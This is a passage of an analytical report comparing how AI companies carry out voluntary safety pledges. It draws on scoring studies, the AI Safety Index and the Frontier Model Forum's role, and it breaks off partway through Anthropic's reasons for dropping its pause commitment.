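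Other criteria are much closer to what the companies promised at Seoul. Every company, for example, scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies score near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. To address the danger that people lose control of an AI system, companies typically describe research they hope to do rather than protections they will have in place.

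Most of the frameworks also let the company decide later what to do. Under them, it "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk against what competitors are doing, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. The loose wording also affects the next level of implementation, because if a company has committed only to "may consider" pausing, even an inspector with access to every email could not show that it broke its word by continuing.

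All these scores are based on documents, and Stelling and colleagues list as their first limitation that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company would get no credit for a powerful risk officer whom its framework never mentions. Another could describe the post in detail and score well without filling it. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

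Such scores go out of date when a company revises its framework. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. They note that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat if the company does not publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

### What do companies disclose about their conduct?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure more directly what companies did under the White House pledge. They turned its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with between two and seven for each promise. For the security of model weights, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limited access to staff who needed it. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which gave 480 scores.

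Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports and safety policies. They then ran a standard query for every company on every indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it returned. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company by its flagship model.

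Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs independently. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper describes this as substantial agreement. However, about half of the final scores are a yes, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, and 75.6% is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

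OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, and Apple last with four, or 13.3%. The stated mean is 53.3%. OpenAI met one more indicator than Anthropic, and Anthropic one more than Google, with each indicator worth 3.3 percentage points. The two scorers differed so often that the order of these three is weak evidence of any real difference between them. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too wide for scorer disagreement to explain, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

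How a company ranks can depend on the level at which implementation is measured. Cohere has published a framework in METR's sense and IBM has not, so a study that counted only published frameworks would put Cohere ahead. But Cohere's framework came last in SaferAI's ranking, and a study that relied on Wang and colleagues would put IBM ahead, because IBM scored 53.3% on the White House indicators and Cohere scored 43.3%.

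### Two averages for the same promise

Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The scores in their appendix match the figure in the abstract. The 16 companies could each earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each, which makes eight points, or 16.7%.

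The other figure, 11 out of 48 (22.9%), includes three points for Palantir. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with a score of zero, but in the appendix it has all three points by default, because Wang and colleagues did not consider it a developer of frontier models. The version in the conference proceedings still contains both figures.

The 17% figure is the more useful of the two because it counts only points that companies earned by disclosing something. Leaving Palantir out of this calculation would be fairer still, since the promise hardly applies to it, and would raise the average to eight out of 45, or 17.8%.

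The three points make more difference to Palantir's own result. Its overall score is 36.7% in the text but 46.7% in the table of scores, and the mean of 53.3% uses the higher number. A rule about promises that do not apply can therefore change a company's score by ten percentage points.

### Points for promises that do not apply

The same rule has a larger effect on the promise to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. Fourteen of the 16 companies have full marks for it, and the average is 92.2%, the highest for any promise. But only eight of the companies develop models that produce sound or images. The other eight received all four points because they had nothing to label, and without them the average is about 84%. This is still high, and Wang and colleagues note that many of the remaining companies follow a common industry standard for recording where an image came from.

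Giving a company four of 30 points for indicators that do not apply to it raises its score, and the effect is largest for low scorers. The table recalculates four companies' scores without those indicators.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Of these, points given by default | Score in the table of results | Score on the indicators that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 | 4 | 80.0% | 76.9% (20 of 26) |
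| IBM | 16 | 4 | 53.3% | 46.2% (12 of 26) |
| Cohere | 13 | 4 | 43.3% | 34.6% (9 of 26) |
| Palantir | 14 | 7 | 46.7% | 30.4% (7 of 23) |

Palantir received half of its points by default. If we remove the default points for all eight companies, and Palantir's three points for weight security, the share of available points that companies earned falls from 53.3% to about 50%. The ranking near the top barely changes, and Google's score becomes almost equal to Anthropic's.

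### Silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues relied on public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models, but not to publish proof that they kept their other promises. Wang and colleagues argue that public disclosure is still a reasonable test for such prominent public promises, and that most companies could reveal more without harming themselves.

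Scoring companies only on what they publish can distort comparisons between them. Suppose one company does 24 of the 30 things being scored but publishes evidence for only 12 of them. It scores 40%. Another does only 15 but publishes evidence for all of them, so it scores 50%. The second company scores higher despite doing less, because it discloses more. Wang and colleagues say that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish.

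The problem is worst for security, where a company may have good reason to keep quiet. Google received no point for protecting the weights of its models against hackers, because the researchers found no information about this for its Gemini models. That does not show that Google leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full disclosure of security measures could weaken them. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

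Companies can also miss a point because they publish too little detail. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no credit for them because it did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Apple said it had attacked its own models manually and automatically, but did not say which risks it was looking for. Either company may have done everything the pledge required.

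Other scores were generous. All 16 companies received a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Cohere received its point for external testing after taking part in a public red-teaming event. Meta received one for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against the same goal. The scores can therefore err in either direction, so adding a fixed allowance for secrecy wouldn't correct them.

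Asking the companies directly is one way round the problem. A journalist at MIT Technology Review did so in 2024, a year after the first signing, and six of the first seven signatories replied. Wang and colleagues say that their findings largely agree with hers. Both found more evidence of technical work than of sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But the companies' answers to her were also self-reported, so this agreement does not show what the companies did internally.

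### What would companies have done without the pledge?

Even a perfect record would not show that the pledge caused a company's conduct. All 16 companies report what their models can do, for example, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this. A company that wants customers will advertise its model's abilities whether or not it has promised the White House to do so.

Companies earned some of their points for work that began before the pledge existed. The search query covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and a few sources are even older. Salesforce's point for protecting children relies on a source from 2019, and Meta's two points for helping with society's greatest challenges rely on documents from 2022. Counting such work is reasonable when measuring whether a company now does what it promised,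 but not when measuring whether the promise changed anything.

Answering that second question would require scores from before the signing and a comparison group of companies that never signed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that signatories went from 40% to 53% over two years while similar companies outside the pledge went from 35% to 46%. The signatories improved by 13 points, but the others improved by 11 without signing, so the pledge might account for only two points. Even that estimate assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their data don't allow even this rough comparison.

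### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Wang study ends before the Seoul deadline of February 2025, so it leaves out the frameworks that companies published in the weeks before the deadline and everything since. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey.

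The reviewers gave letter grades, and the institute converted them to numbers on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. The table shows the overall results and the grades for company safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
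| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02, while Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition to a C may reflect very little change in what it does. The index has also changed between editions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies, and Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier one with 33 indicators. When the list of questions changes, a different grade does not necessarily mean that a company's conduct has changed.

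The index also does not measure whether companies keep a particular pledge. It covers matters such as present-day harms and work for the military, and it includes two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, that signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Alibaba Cloud scored almost the same as Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which signed the Seoul commitments, and both non-signatories scored higher than Mistral, another signatory. A signature is therefore a poor guide to how a company will score, but the companies are too few and too different to conclude that signing has no effect.

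The survey allows companies to report practices that they have not published elsewhere, which should reduce the penalty for not publishing them. But according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. These companies have the four lowest scores in the index. The scores do not show whether this is because companies that neglect safety also ignore surveys about it, or because reviewers gave low marks where they could not see what a company does.

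Mistral objected that the index did not suit its approach, since it releases models that anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit for measures that a developer can apply only while a model runs on its own computers, such as watching for suspicious use. It is weaker for risk assessment before release, which developers of downloadable models can do as well as any other developer. An overall grade combines both kinds of measure, so it helps to check the grades for each area before comparing such companies.

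Only four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) appear in both the index and the study by Wang and colleagues. Among these four, both rank Google third and Meta fourth, and they differ only on whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first. This similarity is reassuring because one ranking came from a checklist and the other from a panel of experts, and they covered different questions about 18 months apart. But both relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, so a company that was merely better at explaining itself would do well in both.

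The panel also considered how companies' promises had changed, which a list of published documents cannot capture. The institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to certain danger levels. One reviewer called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

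A retreat of this kind would not affect METR's count, because all four companies would still have a published framework. It should lower a company's score if someone repeated a study like SaferAI's. Since the Seoul pledge allows changes that a company publishes and explains, a monitor would have to compare the old and new versions of each framework and judge whether the company had adequately explained the changes.

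## Whether AI pledges with an organisation behind them are carried out better

The White House and Seoul pledges have no staff to compare two versions of a framework or otherwise check on signatories. The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to a shared office. Its six members at the end of 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed both pledges and have done more to carry them out than most other signatories. The Forum may have helped them, or it may have brought together the companies that were already doing the most.

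### What the Forum does with its money

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* gives operating revenue as $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million, or about half a million dollars per member, for 2025. In those two years, 55% to 61% of spending went to programmes, 35% to 42% to administration, and 3% or 4% to development (usually fundraising in a non-profit). Unless the Forum spent more than it took in, its programmes cost less than $2 million a year. The report does not give the number of staff.

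This budget is small, but basic monitoring need not cost much. Wang and colleagues used a team of four to score all the White House signatories. The Forum could probably afford to do the same for its six members every year, but they have instead given it mandates to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety and help companies, governments and researchers share information.

Each member has one seat on the board, and the annual report lists no outside directors. Four of the six directors work on policy or public affairs for their companies. To start inspecting its members, the Forum would presumably need the consent of directors whose employers it would inspect.

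Much of the Forum's published work is about company safety frameworks. It first published briefs on what a framework should contain, then technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum intended its reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. A secretariat can make a pledge easier to keep by publishing such guides.

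Some of this work could also bring companies' danger thresholds closer together. In May 2025, the Forum published a brief on an emerging industry consensus about a core biological threshold, the point at which a model's abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. But the brief offers only initial guidance, and the Forum's published membership criteria do not require members to adopt it.

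The Frontier Model Forum has a similar project for hacking. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Assessors consider how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it invited public comments until 21 December 2026. A monitor could use such a scale to check whether a company fixes its worst weaknesses first. But the announcement does not commit members to publishing their ratings or to fixing a serious jailbreak within a set time.

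In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Companies need little supervision to share information that they profit from sharing. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to help detect Chinese competitors that train their models on the outputs of American ones. US officials reportedly estimate that this copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. A developer has less to gain from telling its rivals that its model has come close to a dangerous threshold, and the annual report gives no figures on how often members do so.

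The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund with its own donors: the Forum's four founders, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. One grant paid for a 322-question test on practical problems in virology, which companies, regulators and academics can use. Tests like this help outsiders examine a model. But the fund pays for research, so it is not a dedicated budget for either pledge.

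### What happens when a member retreats

The Forum has no published procedure for dealing with a member that weakens or drops a commitment. This is a practical problem, because the four companies that the Future of Life Institute criticised for weakening or dropping their promises to pause are all listed as members in the Forum's 2025 report. The Forum may have helped its members with their frameworks, but it did not stop these changes.

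Members also choose which new pledges to sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI joined the Paris call for AI safety and security, but Google and Meta had not. The call's signatories promise to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong.

Three members are now planning a separate organisation with a stronger role. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies reportedly hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American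 brokerage firms, and it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to a Chinese news summary, the body would turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice, and the planners were discussing whether it should test models itself (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026).

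If it opens on these terms, AI developers will have something much closer to a pledge with its own staff, money and monitoring. The reports do not describe what it could do to a company that fails to keep its pledge, and there is no record yet to judge it by.

### How members compare with other signatories

On the White House pledge, Wang and colleagues gave the Forum's six members an average score of 74.4% and the ten other companies 40.7%. Every member scored higher than every non-member. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, received 66.7%, while IBM, the highest-scoring non-member, received 53.3%.

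Members also did better on the Seoul pledge. By December 2025, METR had listed frameworks from all six of them, but from only six of the 14 other signatories: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. If we include the documents from IBM and Samsung that only partly fit the promise, the count for other signatories rises to eight.

Chance is not a good explanation for either result. If 12 frameworks had fallen at random among the 20 signatories, all six members would have had one only about 2.4% of the time. On the more generous count of 14 documents, the figure is about 7.7%. The White House result is far less likely to be an accident, because six companies named in advance would take the top six of 16 places in about one in 8,000 random orderings. These calculations do not rule out a selection effect.

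### Points for belonging to the Forum

Forum members received some of their points for being members. In the appendix to their paper, Wang and colleagues cite Forum membership as the reason for a point on two of the 30 indicators: whether a company shares information with other companies, and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information on risks. All six members received both points. Together the two indicators are worth 6.7 percentage points, so they could explain at most a fifth of the gap between the groups.

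The two indicators explain less of the gap than that, because a few non-members earned the same points in other ways. IBM and Salesforce received credit for belonging to the AI Alliance, another industry group, and Stability AI received credit for its commitments to share information about child sexual abuse material. Dropping both indicators for all 16 companies narrows the gap by only about three points.

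These points are also questionable in themselves. The scores stop at the end of 2024, but the members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025. They may well have exchanged information less formally before then, but the points are based on the Forum's purpose, not on evidence of what any particular company had shared.

The rule on promises that do not apply has the opposite effect, because it mostly helps non-members. Of the eight companies it excused from labelling AI-generated sound and images, only Anthropic belongs to the Forum. The table shows each group's share of the available points under different rules.

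| Rule for counting points | Forum members | Other signatories | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators, as published | 74.4% | 40.7% | 34 |
| Without the two indicators linked to membership | 72.6% | 42.1% | 30 |
| Without points given by default | 73.9% | 33.8% | 40 |
| Without either | 72.0% | 34.9% | 37 |

With both corrections, the gap is slightly larger than the published one, so the scoring rules cannot account for it.

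### Where members are ahead

If the Forum caused the difference, we would expect its members to be furthest ahead on the subjects it works on. As a rough test, the next table breaks the scores down by promise, starting with the widest gap. It leaves out the points that companies received by default.

| White House promise | Forum members | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
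| Red-team models | 67% | 17% |
| Share information | 83% | 35% |
| Protect model weights | 44% | 0% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated content | 100% | 58% |
| Research risks to society | 75% | 42.5% |
| Report publicly on models | 81% | 54% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |

Members are well ahead on testing, sharing information and protecting model weights, all of which the Forum works on. The Forum published a brief on basic security practices in July 2024, five months before the cut-off date.

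But the widest gap between members and non-members is on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and the Forum's annual report lists no publication on that subject. Members are also ahead on promises that have little to do with the Forum's focus on severe risks, such as using AI for medical or climate research. Something other than the Forum must explain that lead, perhaps their size or the attention they receive, and it may also explain their lead on testing and security. The Forum may still have an effect, but these results give a reason to expect a smaller one than the overall gap suggests.

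### Who gets in

The Forum's membership rules create a selection effect. According to the Forum's annual report, a member must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and a track record of safety that shows in its documents, review processes and research. These requirements resemble some of the practices that Wang and colleagues scored. For example, all six members received the point for internal red-teaming, but only one of the ten other companies, Nvidia, did. Five of the six members and none of the other companies received the point for reporting safety evaluations. A company that did neither would have had trouble showing the Forum a track record of safety.

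The overlap is even greater for the Seoul pledge, because a company safety framework consists largely of the risk guidelines that applicants to the Forum must publish. Members would therefore probably be more likely than non-members to have a framework even if membership itself had no effect.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum after the other four members had founded it, so only those two had to be admitted. The founders are still a selected group, because companies that set up a safety organisation are likely to have already been interested in safety or to have expected to gain from being seen as interested.

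Entry rules can also change a company's conduct before it becomes a member. To qualify for the Forum, a developer may start publishing its guidelines and give its safety reviewers the power to delay a release. A comparison that removed every difference that existed on the day of joining would miss this effect. Only two of the companies scored were later entrants, so there is very little evidence on how often it happens.

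### Early signing and membership

Companies that signed the White House pledge early also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 average 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that having more time to publish evidence was the main reason, because both groups had more than 15 months. They suggested that the early signatories' business practices were a better match for the pledge.

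However, the early signatories and the Forum's members are almost the same companies. Of the seven early signatories, only Inflection is not a member. The table groups all 16 companies by both characteristics and gives each group's average score.

| | Forum members | Not members |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 74.4% (six companies) | 36.7% (Inflection) |
| Signed later | No companies | 41.1% (nine companies) |

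Inflection signed early but scored below the average of the companies that signed later, so signing early was not enough to produce a high score. This is only weak evidence that membership matters more than the date of signing, because it depends on a single company, which might have scored poorly for reasons of its own. An equally serious problem is that no late signatory had joined the Forum by the end of 2024, so the scores cannot show whether a company like Adobe or Cohere would have done better as a member.

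### Amazon and Meta before and after joining

Amazon and Meta offer the best chance of separating the Forum's effect from selection. They signed the White House pledge in July 2023 and joined the Forum about ten months later, in May 2024. If their practices improved faster after they joined than those of similar companies that stayed out, that would be evidence that the Forum helps.

No such comparison exists. Wang and colleagues scored both companies only once, about seven months after they joined. The sources in the appendix give some idea of what the companies did earlier. Five of Meta's 20 points rest entirely on documents from 2022 or 2023, so joining the Forum cannot have produced them. These points cover labels on AI-generated images, work with other companies on standards for such labels, safety research, a climate partnership and a free course. Most of the remaining evidence is undated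 or from 2024, and the 2024 documents could describe either old or new practices.

The two points for sharing information are the only ones that Amazon and Meta clearly owe to their membership. If they had never joined but had otherwise behaved the same way, each would have scored 60%, still above IBM and all the other companies that did not join.

The four founders average 78.3%, compared with 66.7% for Amazon and Meta. This may be because companies improve the longer they belong, or because the companies keenest on safety founded the Forum. Meta's security record is slight evidence against membership having a quick effect. Seven months after joining, and five months after the Forum's brief on security practices, Meta had no points for protecting model weights. It had said it would detect disloyal insiders, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so.

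The scores may also predate much of the Forum's influence. Its brief on a common biology threshold and its information-sharing agreement date from 2025, after Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. A new round of scoring could show whether members' lead has grown since then.

The timing makes a comparison almost impossible for the Seoul pledge. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in the same month that they promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Both later published one, but the dates do not show whether the pledge, the Forum or neither led them to do so.

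A researcher could still improve on this evidence for the White House pledge by using archived web pages to score Amazon and Meta, and non-members such as IBM and Nvidia, as they stood in April 2024. The researcher could then compare how much each company had changed by the end of the year. With only two companies that joined, the result would be suggestive at best.

### Reporting to an outside secretariat

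A secretariat can sit outside the industry. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has 11 commitments, which Wang and colleagues describe as covering data protection, risk management, technical standards and transparency reporting. They add that companies have not signed up to the code as they have to some national pledges. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a scheme through which developers report on how they apply it. The OECD's staff work for governments, so unlike the Forum, it would not have to monitor the companies that make up its own board.

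This makes the scheme the closest AI example of regular reporting to an outside secretariat. But monitoring also requires someone to check the reports against other evidence, because a company's own account of what it does can't by itself show that it kept its promises.

Reporting can also improve a company's score without changing its conduct. If a questionnaire prompted Salesforce to explain which risks its red-teaming covered, the company might gain a point without running any new tests. A more informative comparison would look at which practices companies began after their first report, and whether companies that do not report began them at the same time. Even then, the companies that volunteer to report may be the ones that were already planning to improve.

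## Why some developers do more than others

If the most willing companies are the ones that join the Forum and volunteer to report, something must have made them more willing. It could be what they sell, how much money they have, where they are based, how they make decisions about risk or how much competition they face. Each of these causes should produce a different pattern in the scores.

### Commercial interest in the measure

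If companies act for profit, nearly all should keep the promises that help sell their products, and few should keep the ones that only cost money. The scores for the White House commitments broadly fit this. Wang and colleagues credited all 16 signatories with reporting what their models can do, and all except Apple with reporting what people should not use them for. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

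The same contrast appears within IBM, which earned six of the seven points for public reporting but none for red-teaming, protecting model weights or rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Business customers want documentation before they buy a model, whereas a reward scheme mostly brings the seller reports of problems with its product.

Companies can also keep a promise by doing the least its wording allows. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, and that OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies, said the promise was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could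 copy themselves, although the pledge explicitly mentions this ability. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor.

Self-interest explains some results less well. A reward scheme only works if outsiders know about it, so a company that has one should want to publicise it, yet half of the signatories scored zero on this promise. Developers also have an obvious interest in protecting their model weights, but that promise had the lowest average score. They may be protecting the weights without saying so.

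The larger problem is that this explanation accounts for differences between promises better than differences between companies. Every developer gains from advertising its models, so that gain cannot explain why OpenAI met 25 indicators and Apple only four. OpenAI may have more to lose from a scandal about frontier models, because they are almost all of its business and only a small part of Apple's. That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how much each company had to lose.

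### Company resources

Money alone does not determine how much a company does. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last, although it had also had the least time to act. Anthropic scored 80.0%, while Amazon and Meta, which are far larger, each scored 66.7%.

Money does not predict the content of company safety frameworks well either. Stelling and colleagues ranked the Emirati company G42 third with a score of 24%, ahead of Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), and Microsoft and Amazon (18% each). SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about this ranking. But Microsoft and Amazon also trail Anthropic and OpenAI on risk governance, where large corporations should have an advantage because they have run audit and compliance departments for years.

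Writing a framework costs little, so money should matter more for what a developer does in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring. A small developer could not do this on the same scale. Money therefore probably affects how much a willing company can do, but not whether it is willing.

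### Place in the supply chain

Some signatories mainly sell chips, business software or data services. A company that trains few models has little to red-team and few weights to protect, so we would expect it to score badly overall, but about as well as the others once the promises that do not apply to it are excluded.

Model developers did not always score higher than other companies. With the points given by default removed, Inflection, which trained its own models, earned seven of the 26 points that applied to it (26.9%), while Palantir, which is not a frontier developer, earned 30.4%. Nvidia and Salesforce each earned 42.3%, more than the model developer Cohere at 34.6%. This correction covers only two of the eight promises, so some companies may still have lost points for work that did not apply to them.

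A company's business may also influence which risks it takes seriously. According to METR, Cohere's framework focuses on misuse such as malware and on harmful outputs such as insecure code or illegal discrimination. A company that sells AI to businesses would hear about these risks from its customers. Of the 12 frameworks METR compared in December 2025, only Cohere's had no conditions for halting either model development or deployment, although companies are supposed to set both under the Seoul pledge. Cohere said it left out risks such as self-replication because it considers research on their likelihood immature. It may do less than Anthropic partly because it believes there is less to guard against.

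### Date of signing

Companies that signed the White House pledge in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the September group. Wang and colleagues guess that the July signatories did better because their business already fitted the pledge, and the pledge's original text supports this. It defined its scope by naming five existing models, all from July signatories: OpenAI's GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. The White House had written the pledge with these companies' products in mind, and then offered much the same promises to companies as different as Adobe and Palantir.

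The Seoul pledge allows a second test of whether signing early matters in itself. By December 2025, ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework (62.5%), compared with two of the four that joined later (50%). One more framework among the later signatories would have reversed the order, so the difference is no evidence of an effect.

### Home country

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul pledge (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. The table sorts all 20 signatories on METR's December 2025 list by home country.

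| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Other countries except China | 6 | 3 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

If the eight companies without frameworks had been picked at random, all three Chinese companies would have been among them about 5% of the time. The pattern is therefore suggestive, but it depends on only three companies. Companies in the same country also differ. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework but the Technology Innovation Institute did not. In South Korea, Naver published one, while Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on a device.

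Chinese developers have made other promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. A July 2025 version added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for others to adopt. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for extra precautions, and crossing a "red line" can stop a model's development or release.

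There is less evidence of what the companies then did. According to Zhang and colleagues, Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not disclose the results, so Chinese developers may be testing more than they publish. In July 2026, Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had a D- for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index.

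Regulation may explain part of the difference. Chinese developers must register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing public AI services that could sway opinion, but the rules mainly concern content, discrimination and individual rights. A company that already has to satisfy its own government on those subjects may see little reason to publish a document on catastrophic risk for a summit abroad. If so, what companies do depends on what a government asks of them, and companies in any country could act differently if asked to.

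### Internal governance

A company that employs people to challenge risky decisions can be expected to make firmer commitments and keep more of them. Few developers describe such people. Of the 12 companies, only Anthropic has a framework that describes the role of a dedicated risk executive in any detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and oversees how the company implements its policy.

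Seven companies score zero on internal audit: Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI still has the second-highest total. It relies on an internal advisory group that reviews test results and safeguards, and on a board committee that can demand information from management. The board can reverse management's decisions. A company can therefore have a comparatively strong framework without internal audit, though it may need internal audit to follow that framework.

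SaferAI's scores allow a rough test of whether companies that score higher on governance also score higher on the other three parts. Across the 12 companies, the correlation between the governance score and the average of the other three is about 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation falls to about 0.27. Google DeepMind scores only 12% on governance, which is below the median, but it is above the median on each of the other parts.

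Even the higher figure would be weak evidence of causation. Both scores come from the same documents, so a company that drafts carefully will do well on both. Concern about severe risks may also lead a company both to appoint a risk officer and to write strict rules. And a company may not do what its governance documents say. xAI scores 75% for whistleblower protection, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, after committing to share such results.

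### Competition and weaker promises

Competition should push companies to drop the commitments that could erode their lead, especially once their models near the thresholds where those commitments take effect. Successive versions of a framework are better evidence of this than a single score, and Stelling and colleagues compared versions from two companies.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped both the figure and the dates. It also replaced the three named internal councils that would oversee decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and it allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

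xAI's draft of February 2025 promised outside testing of its safeguards and set specific capability thresholds. The final version, in August, contained neither. In July, between the two, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The timing is what competition would predict, but it does not prove xAI's motive, and neither company explained its changes clearly enough for outsiders to judge.

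### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic did explain itself. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was no longer enough to show that the risk was low, but did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
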